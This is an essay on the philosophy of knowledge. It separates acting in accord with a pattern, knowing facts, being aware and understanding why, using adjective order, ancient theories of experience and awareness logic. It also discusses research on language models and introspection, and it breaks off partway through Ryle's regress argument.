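# Knowing That and Being Aware: Whether Systems Can Act on Learned Patterns Without Theoretical Understanding

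## Four relations a system can have to a pattern

Philosophers have long distinguished between doing something correctly and knowing why it is correct. Children, for example, speak in grammatical sentences years before anyone tells them what a verb is. The same distinction is now used to discuss trained systems, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. These programs reproduce patterns in language and in the motion of planets, but people disagree about whether they know or understand anything about those patterns. The disagreement is partly about the programs themselves and partly a result of using "know", "aware" and "understand" to mean several different things.

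Fluent English speakers, for example, say "a small red box" and hardly ever "a red small box". Foreign learners memorise the order as a list, which The Christian Science Monitor's *Explaining the ‘royal order’ of adjective placement* gives as opinion, size, age, shape, colour, origin, material, purpose. Native speakers mostly follow the order without noticing. According to The Conversation's *Beware the bad big wolf*, they agree that "red big dog" sounds wrong but don't know why. The list is only roughly right. The linguist Anne Curzan puts its success at nearly 80 per cent, as Michigan Public (2016) reported, and "Big Bad Wolf" breaks it by putting size before opinion. Native speakers still say "Big Bad Wolf", so the list is probably not what guides them.

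Take one such speaker, Anna, who has never heard of any rule about adjectives. There are four relations she might have to the pattern, and she can have some without the others.

1. *Acting in accord with the pattern.* Anna's phrases come out in the usual order. Years of hearing English shaped her speech to fit, which makes this learned action. A machine that shuffled words at random and happened to print "small red box" would match the pattern too, with nothing behind the match.
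2. *Knowing that particular cases are so.* When a friend says "a red small box", Anna can tell that the phrase is off. This is knowing that, or propositional knowledge: knowledge of a fact. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge*, it is what philosophers normally mean by "know".
3. *Being aware that one follows the pattern.* Anna might notice one day that she always puts size before colour. Most people never do.
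4. *Understanding why the pattern holds.* For this she would have to grasp what explains the order, well enough to explain it and to reason about new cases.

(The philosopher Gilbert Ryle would add that Anna knows how to order adjectives, and that this is something other than knowing facts.)

A person can also be able to state a pattern without using it fluently. Quartz's *How non-English speakers are taught this crazy English grammar rule you know* describes students in Hungary who learn the rule by heart from a grammar book and think the order through when they need it. Such a student can state the rule she is applying but may still be slower with it than Anna, who can't state it. The student also knows the rule only as a list, which doesn't explain why the words go in that order.

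Linguists have tried to explain adjective order for more than a century. *On the grammatical source of adjective ordering preferences* (Scontras, Degen and Goodman, 2019) traces it to subjectivity. Two people can disagree about whether a box is small without either being wrong, but they can hardly do so about whether it is cardboard. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, participants chose between phrases such as "the small brown chair" and "the brown small chair", and also rated how subjective each adjective was. They preferred to put more subjective adjectives farther from the noun. Subjectivity accounted for at least three quarters of the variation in their preferences. A rival idea, that adjectives for more essential properties sit closer to the noun, accounted for none of it.

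They propose that this order helps listeners identify the object. Someone who hears "small brown cardboard box" has to work out which box the speaker means. "Cardboard" combines with the noun first and reliably narrows the candidates, because speaker and listener will agree about which boxes are cardboard. "Small" combines last, when there are fewer boxes left to disagree about. The idea also fits languages that put adjectives after the noun, where the usual order is the reverse of the English one.

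That is understanding why, or a good start on it. In *Evaluating a Century of Progress on the Cognitive Science of Adjective Ordering*, Dyer, Torres and colleagues (2023) found that the theories have improved over the decades but still leave a considerable gap. The best combinations of factors explain only about 71 per cent of human preferences, according to Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024), who cite that review in *Black Big Boxes*. So hundreds of millions of people act on a pattern that nobody can yet fully explain.

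### Aware of what?

Whether Anna is aware of adjective order depends on what "adjective order" refers to. She is aware of the facts that the pattern concerns, such as that one phrase is fine and another sounds wrong. She is unaware that she follows the pattern, since she has never noticed that she puts size before colour. She is also unaware of the principle behind it, whether that means the textbook list or the explanation from subjectivity. Awareness that something is the case is usually called factual awareness, and it may or may not amount to knowledge. Awareness of the general rule or explanation is usually called theoretical awareness.

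Being aware of a rule and being aware of one's own use of it also don't always occur together. The Hungarian student is aware of both. A linguist who studies Indonesian adjectives without speaking Indonesian may be aware of the principle but never use it herself.

Arguments about what someone knows go wrong when the object of the knowledge changes halfway through. Anna's ignorance of the rule is no evidence that she doesn't know "a red small box" is wrong. Someone who argues that she can't state the rule, so isn't aware of what she is doing, so doesn't really know the phrase is wrong has moved from the principle to her own conduct and then to a fact about a phrase. It is also a mistake to infer that Anna must at some level know the rule because she judges every phrase correctly. She may know it, but her correct judgments alone don't show this, since something other than a rule could produce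 them.

### Plato and Aristotle on experience and theory

The contrast between practice and explanation goes back at least to Plato's *Gorgias*. Socrates tells Polus that cookery is a "habitude or knack" rather than an art, because a cook cannot explain what his ingredients really are or why they have the effects they do, whereas a doctor can explain his remedies (Perseus edition). Later, he says the cook relies on routine and merely preserves "a memory of what is wont to result" (Lamb's 1925 translation).

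Socrates also complains that cookery aims at pleasure and ignores what is good for the body. This complaint is separate from the first, because a practitioner could aim at health and still be unable to explain what he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne* relates an example from Plato's *Laws*, in which a slave doctor treats patients from experience alone and can give no reasons for what he does, while the doctor of free men explains the treatment to his patients.

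Plato's *Meno* (in Lamb's 1924 translation) takes up the question of what an account adds if the treatment works with or without one. Its example is the road to Larisa, a town in Thessaly. Socrates grants that a man who has never travelled the road, but has the right opinion about which one it is, will guide others there just as well as a man who knows it. Meno then wonders why anyone should prize knowledge more than right opinion. Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which according to legend ran away unless somebody tied them up. True opinions also run away, he says, until a person fastens them with "causal reasoning", or, in the plainer version in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Text Analysis Presentation*, with an account of the reason why. Once fastened, they become knowledge and stay put.

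This is only partly convincing as a claim about stability. Anna's sense of adjective order has no reasons holding it in place, but it will probably last her whole life, because repetition can also keep something stable. Socrates is more convincing about opinions like the one about the road, which a confident stranger could talk a man out of.

Aristotle's *Metaphysics* gives the contrast the form that later philosophers inherited. A person of experience remembers that a certain remedy helped Callias, Socrates and many others when they had a certain disease. A person with the art of medicine judges that the remedy helps everyone of a certain constitution, such as bilious people with a burning fever, and knows the cause. People of experience "know that the thing is so, but do not know why". Aristotle takes the ability to teach as the mark of someone who knows. But he grants that experience is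 in no way inferior for the purposes of action, and that someone with theory and no experience will often fail to cure, because the patient is always an individual.

A few lines later Aristotle is harsher. He writes that manual workers are like lifeless things that act without knowing what they do, as fire burns, except that they act through habit and fire by nature. This differs from knowing that a thing is so without knowing why, because the man who remembers that the remedy helped Callias knows a fact, while fire knows nothing. Aristotle moves from one condition to the other within a paragraph, and the same shift occurs in modern arguments about machines.

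In *Knowledge-that Is Knowledge-of*, Moss (2025) reads Aristotle as treating the steps as degrees of a single relation, something like familiarity, that a person can have to people, places or facts. Slight acquaintance is the lowest degree and understanding is the highest. On this view, the linguist is just better acquainted with adjective order than Anna is. That may be right, but we would still have to find out how far up the scale a given person or program is.

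Doctors in the following centuries disagreed about what this meant in practice. The medical Empiricists, the first to use that name, held that experience was all a physician needed. They argued plausibly that reasoning from observed associations leads people to agree, whereas theories about hidden causes lead to disputes that nobody can settle. Galen, the most influential physician of the Roman world, replied that doctors must look for underlying causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient and Medieval Empiricism* (2017) reports his objection that the Empiricists had no systematic way to choose a treatment for cases unlike those they had already met. Seeing whether someone can treat an unfamiliar case is a better test than asking them to explain causes, because a person can memorize an explanation.

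### Neural networks, training and language models

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers using many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. A network often has billions of weights, and they determine its output for any input. Before training, the weights are random and the output is useless.

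Training adjusts them. The training program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer and computes the loss, a single number for how far off the output was. Then it calculates, for each weight, how quickly the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and it moves the weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × (rate at which the loss rises with that weight)

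After many such steps, the network's outputs are good, often on inputs that were not among the examples. No one writes down the pattern for the network to follow.

A language model is a neural network that works on text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The training loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the word that came next. If the text reads "a small red box" and the model gave "box" a probability of 0.2 after the first three words, the loss is about 1.6; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. Companies that make chat assistants then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model learned its own strategies for solving problems and that the company does not understand how the model does most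 of what it does.

Models can learn adjective order from this kind of prediction alone. Jumelet and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, whose developers saved copies at many stages of training. They took 9,396 sentences in which two adjectives precede a noun, swapped the adjectives, and compared the probabilities each model gave the two versions. The smallest model gave the original order a higher probability 85 per cent of the time, and the largest about 92 per cent. In the model they tracked through training, this preference had formed after roughly 1.5 per cent of it.

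Much of this looks like Plato's cook. Choosing whichever order of two adjectives is more common in the training text gives the original order in 87 per cent of cases, without any network. But copies of the models saved early in training had not yet met many of the pairs in either order, and on those they still chose correctly up to about 85 per cent of the time, which they could not have done from memory of past pairs. Galen's objection therefore doesn't fully apply, although a new pair of familiar adjectives is only mildly novel. A model could order such a pair by having learned roughly where each adjective tends to stand, without having anything that corresponds to the reason why.

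Training can clearly make a system act in accord with a pattern. We don't yet know which of the other three relations it can produce, or how anyone could tell.

One would simply ask Anna, but asking a language model is less informative because its training text probably includes grammar books. If the model recites the textbook order of adjectives, it may be repeating what people wrote about English rather than describing how it chooses its own words.

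Anthropic found a case of this in arithmetic when its researchers traced how its model Claude adds 36 and 59. Claude ran two calculations in parallel, one to estimate the rough size of the answer and the other to determine the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. Anthropic concludes that the model "seems to be unaware" of its own strategy, and suggests that it learned to explain sums from human explanations but had to learn to do them by itself. The conclusion is fair if it refers to awareness of the model's own procedure. It doesn't show that Claude is ignorant of the sum, which it got right, or of the principle of addition, since the method it described is correct.

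Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for the same gap in grammar. They gave 21 openly available models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and recorded which sentence each model assigned a higher probability and which it picked when asked directly. All the models beat chance on both measures, but the two measures agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

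Weak agreement does not rule out some self-knowledge, so Song and colleagues added a comparison. If a model draws on its own grammar when it answers, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-twin, such as the same model trained from a different random start. They found no such advantage. The models date from 2024 and were not specifically trained to describe themselves, so the result may not hold for later models. But it does mean that a correct answer about grammar is better evidence of what a model has learned about English than of what guides its own sentences.

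## Knowing a fact and being aware of it

When Anna hears "a red small box", she can tell that the phrase is wrong. It is equally natural to say that she knows it is wrong or that she is aware of it. People who criticise each other switch freely between "you knew it would hurt her" and "you were aware that it would hurt her". Some philosophers conclude that the two expressions refer to the same state. Others think that someone can be aware of a fact without knowing it. If they are right, a person or program may be aware of many facts it does not know.

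"Aware" also has many uses that do not concern facts. The philosopher Paul Silva, in *Awareness*, notes that people can be aware of a cat, its colour, its arrival, the meaning of a sentence about it, or how to scare it. Factual awareness is only one kind of awareness. Being aware of the fact that a cat is nearby is the same as being aware that a cat is nearby. It is different from being aware of the cat, because someone could be aware of the cat while mistaking it for a dog.

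### What the two states share

Both states require truth. If the borders are open, nobody can know or be aware that they are closed, however confident people are. Both states also require concepts. A person who doesn't know what a cat is could look at one and so be aware of it, but she could not know or be aware that a cat was in the room.

To know a fact or be aware of it, a person must be in a state that is connected to the fact as well as accurate. Silva imagines a pill that gives people random beliefs. A man who takes it comes to believe that a clown has just stumbled into a tree near his home, and by coincidence one has. He neither knows this nor is aware of it. There is no generally accepted account of what the connection must be, for awareness or for knowledge.

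A person can know a fact, and be aware of it, without attending to it. Most adults know and are aware that five times five is twenty-five, even when they are thinking about lunch. "She knew that" and "she was aware that" also don't specify how the person found out, whereas "she saw that" and "she remembered that" do.

Anyone who knows a fact also seems to be aware of it. "She knows that he arrived, but she isn't aware that he arrived" sounds like a contradiction, and both sides of the debate accept that it is one. They disagree about whether everyone who is aware of a fact also knows it.

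### The view that awareness is knowledge

Clayton Littlejohn's *Knowledge and Awareness* defends the simplest view, that a person is aware that *p* if and only if she knows that *p*, where *p* is any statement. Littlejohn was replying to Duncan Pritchard, who held that someone who knows something by perception always has a reason for her belief, one she can find by reflection. For example, if she knows that an owl is on the branch, her reason is that she sees that it is an owl. Littlejohn argues that to have that reason she must be aware of it, and if being aware of it is knowing it, she needs a further reason for that knowledge, and so on without end.

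Littlejohn escapes the regress by denying that all knowledge rests on reasons. For example, people know which of their crossed legs is on top without working it out from a tickle or any other clue. Another way to escape is to say that a person can be aware of her reason without believing it, so her awareness isn't yet knowledge and needs no support. Littlejohn replies that being aware that a cheese is washed-rind requires applying concepts that go beyond anything in perceptual experience, and that applying them in this way is distinctive of belief. But people also apply the concept when they merely wonder whether the cheese is washed-rind. He needs the stronger claim that nobody can register the fact as true without believing it, which Silva denies.

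Littlejohn's equation fits a larger programme called knowledge-first epistemology. Many epistemologists had tried to define knowledge as justified true belief plus something more. Justified true belief is not enough, because someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a true and reasonable belief about the time but doesn't know it. Each new definition met a counterexample, and they added another condition. Timothy Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, recalls that this struck him as a degenerating line of research when he was still a student. He came to treat knowledge as the starting point of epistemology instead of trying to define it.

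In *A State of Mind* (2000), Williamson argues that knowing is a mental state in its own right, as believing and hoping are. One consequence is that people can't always tell which mental state they are in. He describes a well-informed citizen who has not yet heard that Lincoln has just died. The man no longer knows that Lincoln is President, because it is no longer true, but he can't tell that anything has changed.

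Williamson calls an attitude factive if a person can have it only towards truths. Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are factive, while believing and hoping are not. He holds that knowing is the most general factive state, so anyone in a factive state knows the fact in question. French reports his example in *Does Propositional Seeing Entail Propositional Knowledge?*: "If you see that it is raining, then you know that it is raining." Being aware that it is raining looks like a factive state too. If it is, and Williamson is right, nobody can be aware of a fact without knowing it.

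### Silva's argument that awareness is the wider state

In *Awareness and the Substructure of Knowledge*, Silva (2023) gives awareness the place that Williamson gives to knowledge. Poston (2025) contrasts the two claims in a review of the book. Silva holds that knowledge is one kind of factual awareness, so a person can be aware of a fact without knowing it.

1. Knowledge is a kind of true belief that is not true by accident.
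2. Believing something is one way of representing it as being so.
3. There are other ways. Two lines can seem unequal to someone who doesn't believe that they are.
4. These other representations can also be true, and true by more than accident.
5. So there is a wider state, non-accidental true representation, and knowledge is one kind of it.

The steps are plausible, but they establish less than Silva wants. They show that one can define a state wider than knowledge, but not that people mean this state by "aware". Silva calls the wider state awareness* to distinguish it from awareness in the ordinary sense.

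Williamson's work also suggests a reason to doubt that the wider state is a single state of mind. He points out that believing truly that it is raining lies between believing it and knowing it, yet is only a mental state combined with a fact about the weather. He compares this to the property of being a triangle whose sides look equal to the naked eye. Every equilateral triangle has that property, and only triangles have it, but it isn't a geometrical property because it depends on human eyesight. Non-accidental true representation could be a similar mixture. Silva therefore needs examples in which people are clearly aware of something, in the ordinary sense, and clearly don't know it.

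### Awareness without belief

A careful reasoner expertly deduces a conclusion from things she knows. It seems to her to follow, but she knows she sometimes makes mistakes, so she checks her work three times before she believes it. Silva holds that she was aware that the conclusion was true from the moment she deduced it. She didn't yet know it, because knowledge requires belief. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to rely on it by asserting it, acting on it and using it as a premise. He stipulates that someone with none of these dispositions doesn't believe it.

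Littlejohn could reply that the reasoner already believes the conclusion, only less firmly than she will later. People often check things they already believe, as when travellers pat their pockets for a passport. But if she has none of the dispositions and wouldn't bet anything on her result, it is less natural to say she is aware that the conclusion is true. She seems to be aware only that it appears to follow.

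Someone could also accept Silva's description of the reasoner but conclude instead that knowledge doesn't require belief. Silva drew this conclusion himself in *Beliefless Knowing* (2019), where he assumed that whoever is aware of a fact knows it, an assumption he has since given up. Either conclusion would be awkward for Williamson, who assumes that knowing entails believing. *Has Williamson's Claim that Knowledge Is the most General Factive Mental State Been Disproved?* (2021) divides the recent attacks on him in the same way, into attempts to find factive states without knowledge and attempts to find knowledge without belief.

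Silva's *Possessing reasons* offers a version that doesn't depend on caution. Suppose someone learns that North Rhine-Westphalia is the most populous state in Germany and that Germany has no more than 85 million residents. She already knows that these facts together entail that North Rhine-Westphalia has no more than 85 million residents. She still needs a moment to form the new belief, and Silva says that during that moment she is aware of the conclusion without believing it. The obvious reply is that she is only in a position to know it.

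To block this reply, Silva adds psychologists who always step in before the person in the example forms the belief and tell her, falsely but convincingly, that they made up the evidence. In this version, she would never have come to know the conclusion, so she was not in a position to know it, but for an instant she had it as a reason to start revising her beliefs. But the instant is too short for intuitions about it to be worth much, and her knowledge of the premises and what they entail is enough to explain why she should start revising.

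Silva's cases of self-defeat are better, because there the gap between awareness and knowledge is permanent. For example, a lamp might be wired to a brain scanner that keeps it on unless Maya believes it is on. Maya knows how the scanner works and knows that she has no belief about the lamp yet, so it follows that the lamp is on. But if she comes to believe this, the lamp goes off, so she can never know that it is on. On Silva's account, she can still be aware that it is on, and this gives her a reason to bet on it. However, betting means acting on the conclusion, and Silva counts readiness to act on something among the marks of believing it. Maya may therefore be able to bet on the lamp only by coming close to the belief that would switch it off.

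The other cases involve perception. Barney is driving past barns, all of them real. Somebody has given him reason to think the area might be full of fakes that look just like barns from the road, and somebody else has assured him that it very probably isn't. He looks straight at a barn and it seems to him to be one, but out of excessive caution he withholds belief. Silva says that Barney sees that a barn is nearby, and that anyone who sees that something is so is aware that it is so.

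French gives the best reply to cases of this kind. Barney sees the barn, but "he sees that a barn is nearby" attributes something more to him. A blind person can truthfully say "I can see that Jane's argument is valid", where "see" means something like "realise". French argues that "see that" keeps this meaning when eyesight is involved. "Jane can see that it is raining" is true if and only if some visual experience of hers is the basis on which she knows that it is raining. If so, Barney doesn't see that a barn is nearby, because he doesn't know it. In a parallel dispute about memory, Moon's *Remembering entails knowing* (2013) defends the view in its title against Sven Bernecker's attack.

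French's account of the phrase is hard to reconcile with some ordinary remarks. A man who distrusted his eyes might say later, "I saw that it was a barn, but I couldn't believe it." People talk like this, though perhaps loosely. Barney's case depends on a disputed phrase, so it is weak evidence by itself.

Silva has another example that avoids the word "see". The philosopher Christopher Peacocke describes a dental patient whose mouth is completely numb. When the dentist asks him to open it, he is aware that he is opening it, though he feels nothing. Peacocke says this awareness is independent of belief. But an ordinary patient surely does believe that he is opening his mouth, and Littlejohn can say that he knows it without clues, as people know the position of their legs. The example would separate awareness from belief only if the patient doubted that his jaw was moving, and then it is much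 less obvious that he would still be aware of it.

### Luck and misleading evidence

Silva's remaining cases involve people who do believe the truth. Zenen lives with Craig, whose twin, Brian, visits once a year. Zenen doesn't know when Brian will visit and can't tell the twins apart. He looks directly at Craig in the house and believes that Craig is in the house. At that moment Brian is arriving in a taxi. Zenen could easily have been looking out of the window instead, and he would then have mistaken Brian for Craig and concluded that Craig was not in the house.

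This is a case of environmental luck, in which nothing goes wrong in the way Zenen forms his belief, but something in his surroundings could easily have misled him. Silva thinks that such luck rules out knowledge but not awareness. Littlejohn denies that people in these cases are aware of the fact. One can also object that Zenen does know. The belief he might easily have formed would have come from looking out of the window, and it is not clear why that should count against what he learned by looking at Craig.

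Silva can explain why people disagree about environmental luck. Most specialists who write about it deny that it is compatible with knowledge, while many other philosophers, and most people without philosophical training, are willing to say that the lucky person knows. In Silva's view, the second group has noticed awareness, a real state very close to knowledge, and mistaken it for knowledge. The explanation is neat, but it presupposes the distinction between awareness and knowledge, so it can't also be the evidence for that distinction.

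In the last case, which is imaginary, the logician Kurt Gödel expertly proves that one statement entails another. Later, people he has every reason to trust give him strong but misleading evidence that he made a mistake. He still can't give up his belief. According to Silva, he no longer has sufficient reason for the belief and so has lost his knowledge, but he is still aware that the entailment holds.

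Awareness is hardest to deny in this case, because it would be strange if a lie could make Gödel unaware of a theorem he proved, still believes and perhaps remembers proving. A defender of Littlejohn's equation should instead say that Gödel still knows the theorem and is unreasonable to trust his proof over his colleagues. Silva can't accept that, because he thinks knowing something partly consists in believing it for sufficient reasons. He cites Plato, Descartes and Kant among the many who agree. The case should persuade someone who accepts this requirement, but it won't persuade someone who thinks knowledge can survive a person's good reasons for doubt.

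Talk of ignorance provides some independent evidence. Silva and Siscoe argue in *Ignorance and Awareness* that being ignorant of a fact is being unaware of it, rather than not knowing it or not truly believing it. Gödel, for example, hardly seems ignorant of his theorem. *Awareness by Degree* applies the same thought to someone who holds a losing ticket in a large lottery and hasn't yet seen the result of the draw. Epistemologists commonly deny that she knows the ticket has lost, yet it also sounds wrong to call her ignorant of it, since the news won't surprise her. This example is less convincing than Gödel's, because if she were already aware that the ticket had lost, she would have no reason to keep it until she saw the result.

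A better test may be what a person can act on. A driver who needs shelter in a region full of fake barns runs to the one real barn. Asked why, he would say "because it's a barn". Silva thinks he has that fact as his reason, even though he was right only by luck and so doesn't know it. Littlejohn (2017), in *How and why knowledge is first*, holds that a person must know a fact to have it as a reason.

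The two agree about Agnes, an example of Littlejohn's. She lives inside a machine that feeds her experiences. It seems to her that her brother is crossing the stage at his graduation, and by coincidence he is. She is happy because she believes that he is graduating, but the graduation itself can't be her reason for being happy, since she is cut off from it. The driver isn't cut off from his barn, because he is looking at a real barn that a farmer built, so the comparison with Agnes does favour Silva.

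In Silva's finished theory, awareness comes before reasons, and reasons come before knowledge. A person is aware that *p* when she represents *p* truly because of a sufficiently reliable ability to represent things truly. She knows that *p* when she believes it for sufficient reasons, which are facts she is aware of, and could not easily have been wrong. This gives Silva a different way out of the regress that troubled Littlejohn. The facts that support a belief don't have to be known first, because being aware of them is enough, and awareness doesn't itself need reasons. This result is attractive to anyone who wants to keep the link between knowledge and reasons, but Littlejohn doesn't need it because he has given up that link.

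### Degrees of awareness

*Awareness by Degree* makes a different argument, based on grammar. People can be slightly, somewhat, very or fully aware that it is raining, but nobody somewhat knows it. Lucy can be more aware that smoking causes cancer than that sunbathing does, but "Lucy knows that it's raining more than she knows that it's hailing" is barely grammatical. The paper concludes that if awareness comes in degrees and knowledge doesn't, they can't be the same state.

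The phrase "knows very well" is only an apparent counterexample, because "well" usually adds a scale of its own. In "a well written article", it describes the article's quality, not how much of it exists. After "knows", "well" may not add a scale at all and seems to be there for emphasis. We don't say that someone "poorly knows" that smoking causes cancer, and "she knows it, but she doesn't know it well" sounds almost contradictory.

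Four people illustrate what the degrees might measure. A janitor in a supply closet bumps into the wall and makes a noise.

- Noel sees it happen and knows that a person caused the noise.
- Susan sees it too, but researchers have told her that she has a 65 per cent chance of having taken a drug that distorts sight and hearing. The study was a hoax and there was no drug. She doesn't believe what she seems to see.
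- Bart, in the office next door, only hears the bump. He knows that people often cause such noises in the closet, and that falling supplies do so too.
- Carl lives on the other side of the world and has never heard of the building.

*Awareness by Degree* ranks them in that order, from Noel, who is completely aware that a person caused the noise, to Carl, who is not aware of it at all. The stronger a person's reasons are, the more aware that person is, provided that the reasons are connected to the fact. Bart is slightly aware that a person caused the noise without being aware of it, just as a damp towel is slightly wet without being wet.

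This account of the scale doesn't fit every use of the phrase. One of the paper's newspaper examples describes black students in the 1960s who were "highly aware" that mostly white schools were physically unsafe for them. Here "highly aware" probably means that the danger was constantly on their minds, not that they had strong evidence of it. If degrees of awareness sometimes measure how prominent a fact is in someone's thoughts, the grammar doesn't show that a person can be aware of something without the evidence to know it.

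Even if the degrees do measure reasons, knowledge could be the top of the scale. *Awareness by Degree* presents as attractive the idea that knowing something might just be being completely aware of it. Its reservation is that knowledge seems to require belief, so it suggests that complete awareness might only put a person in a position to know. Littlejohn's equation could still hold if "aware", with no qualifier, means completely aware. But "she was aware that I was angry, but not completely aware until I explained" sounds consistent, which counts against that reading. The paper reasonably treats this as a slight advantage for those who separate awareness from knowledge.

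### Awareness without consciousness

Silva gives several reasons to distinguish awareness from consciousness, although people also equate the two in everyday talk and philosophers have sometimes done so deliberately. "Conscious of" and "aware of" take many of the same objects, both come in degrees, and whoever is conscious of a thing is aware of it. But being conscious of a fact seems to require at least some attention to it, while being aware of it does not. A woman who has tasted toasted halloumi is still aware of what it is like when she is asleep, because she hasn't forgotten, but she can't be conscious of it then. The phrase "consciously aware" is also useful because it distinguishes one way of being aware from others, whereas "consciously conscious" is not.

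David Chalmers distinguished awareness from consciousness in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). *Awareness by Degree* quotes his example of a person who is aware that there is a bicycle downstairs without experiencing one at the time. Chalmers thinks awareness raises few deep metaphysical problems. Cognitive science can study how natural and artificial systems might function so as to be aware, and he sees little reason to think it will fail. He treats consciousness, in the sense of there being something it is like to be in a state, as a much harder problem.

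If awareness doesn't require consciousness, a being with no experiences might be aware of facts. Silva's examples are "sufficiently advanced large language models" and philosophers' zombies, which are imaginary creatures that function exactly as people do but feel nothing. He thinks that awareness of facts supplies reasons and, in good conditions, can amount to knowledge, so such beings might also respond to reasons and know things. He says only that this arguably follows, and doesn't say that any existing model qualifies. To be aware of a fact on his definition, a model would need to have the relevant concepts and represent the fact truly by exercising a reliable ability. It wouldn't need to be able to report what it represented, so psychological tests that rely on people's reports, and tests of models' reports about themselves, can miss this kind of awareness.

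Silva names Declan Smithies as a philosopher likely to disagree. According to Tony Cheng's summary, which Downes quotes, Smithies holds that consciousness "makes justification and knowledge possible" and that nothing else can play this role. On this view, perception justifies a belief because it presents the world to the person in a particular way. A camera connected to a reliable classifier might label every barn correctly and still have no justification for anything, because nothing would appear to it. Downes is sceptical and asks whether perception has this presentational force or Smithies only infers that it must.

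The examples of sleepers and unattended bicycles show that people can be aware of a fact at a moment when they are not conscious of it, but they don't settle the matter. The sleeper tasted halloumi while she was awake, and she can recall the taste tomorrow. Smithies could accept everything Silva says about her and still insist that a creature that had never been conscious would be aware of nothing. To show that zombies or language models could be aware of facts, Silva needs to be right about his definition of awareness, which requires only truth, representation and reliable ability. Someone who thinks that representing a fact, in the relevant sense, already requires consciousness will reject that definition.

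### Awareness in logic

Logicians needed a notion of awareness for a more technical reason, the problem of logical omniscience. Standard epistemic logic represents an agent's information as a set of possible worlds, the ways things might be for all she can tell. She knows a statement φ if it is true in all of them. If she knows φ, and φ entails ψ, then ψ is also true in all those worlds, so she knows ψ too. An agent who knows the axioms of arithmetic therefore knows every theorem that follows from them, including those that mathematicians will need centuries to prove.

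Awareness logic deals with it by dividing knowledge in two. An agent has implicit knowledge of φ if her information settles φ, which is the standard condition. She has explicit knowledge only if she is also aware of φ:

explicit knowledge of φ = implicit knowledge of φ + awareness of φ

"Aware of φ" here means only that she is entertaining φ, as Fernández-Fernández and Velázquez-Quesada explain in *Awareness of and awareness that*. She may accept it, reject it or have no view. One can model this with a list of the basic statements she is entertaining. She is aware of a complex statement when all its basic parts are on the list, so she is aware of "not *q*" whenever she is aware of *q*.

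Lena is having breakfast. Let *p* be "today is Monday" and *q* be "the museum is closed". Each statement can be true or false, which gives four combinations. Lena knows that it is Monday, which eliminates the two in which *p* is false. Years ago she learned that the museum closes on Mondays, which eliminates the one in which *p* is true and *q* is false. Only the combination in which both are true remains, so her information implies that the museum is closed. But she isn't thinking about the museum, and *q* isn't among the statements she is aware of. She therefore knows *q* implicitly but not explicitly.

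Now a friend asks whether the museum is open. The question puts *q* on Lena's list, so by the original definition she at once knows explicitly that the museum is closed. This causes no problem in her case, but it shows that agents in the original logic remain omniscient about whatever they think of. A mathematician who understands a theorem that follows from her axioms explicitly knows that it is true as soon as somebody asks her about it.

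Fernández-Fernández and Velázquez-Quesada therefore add a second condition, awareness *that* φ, meaning the agent has acknowledged φ as true. They represent it as a separate list of statements for each possible world, and the list can contain two statements without containing what follows from them. They define explicit knowledge of φ as awareness of φ together with awareness that φ. Lena becomes aware of *q* when her friend asks the question, but she becomes aware that *q* only when she puts the day and the rule together.

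| | Her information settles *q* | Aware of *q* | Aware that *q* | Explicit knowledge of *q* (original) | Explicit knowledge of *q* (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena is having breakfast | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Her friend asks about the museum | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| She works out that it is closed | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| She goes back to her newspaper | yes | no | yes | no | no |

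Some omniscience remains in the revised logic. The list of acknowledged truths identifies each statement only by the worlds in which it is true, so an agent who acknowledges one statement also acknowledges every other statement that is true in exactly the same worlds. She can lack explicit knowledge of an equivalent statement only if it mentions something she isn't thinking about.

Awareness *of* a proposition in either logic is much weaker than Silva's factual awareness. A person can be aware of a false proposition, or of a true one that she doubts. Williamson makes the same distinction when he says that someone who wonders whether it is cold is acquainted with the proposition that it is cold, but doesn't thereby know it. *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (Naumov and Pavlova, 2026) departs from the tradition by treating awareness of objects as a form of knowledge distinct from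 knowledge of facts.

Awareness *that* is closer to Silva's notion because it can continue after the person's attention has moved elsewhere, although under the basic definition, what the agent has acknowledged doesn't have to be true. The logicians also use "explicit" more narrowly than usual. Knowledge is normally explicit if a person can consult or state it, and Lena can still do that after she goes back to her newspaper. Silva and Littlejohn would both say that she knows the museum is closed and is aware of it. In the logicians' sense, her knowledge is no longer explicit, but only because she has stopped thinking about the museum.

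## Knowing how to do something without knowing the theory

Unlike Lena, who can say what she knows about the museum, Anna knows how to order adjectives but can't say how she does it. Most people who swim or ride a bicycle can't say how they do it either. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether such people know facts they can't put into words or have a different kind of knowledge.

The debate began when Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the doctrine that an action is intelligent only if the person also considers propositions, especially rules about how to act. He thought the doctrine might go back to Plato, and he called its supporters intellectualists.

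Ryle imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them and can recite them on demand, but still plays stupidly. An intellectualist might answer that the opponent has only learned the maxims by rote, and would play well if he thought of the right one at the right moment. But even then, he might not see that the maxim fits the position, or might see that it fits but not know how to apply it. Teaching him more maxims about when to use the first ones wouldn't help, because he would have the same trouble applying those.

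### Ryle's regress argument

Ryle also argued that the doctrine would make it impossible to do anything intelligently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs the argument from premises like these:

1. Whenever people do something, they use their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
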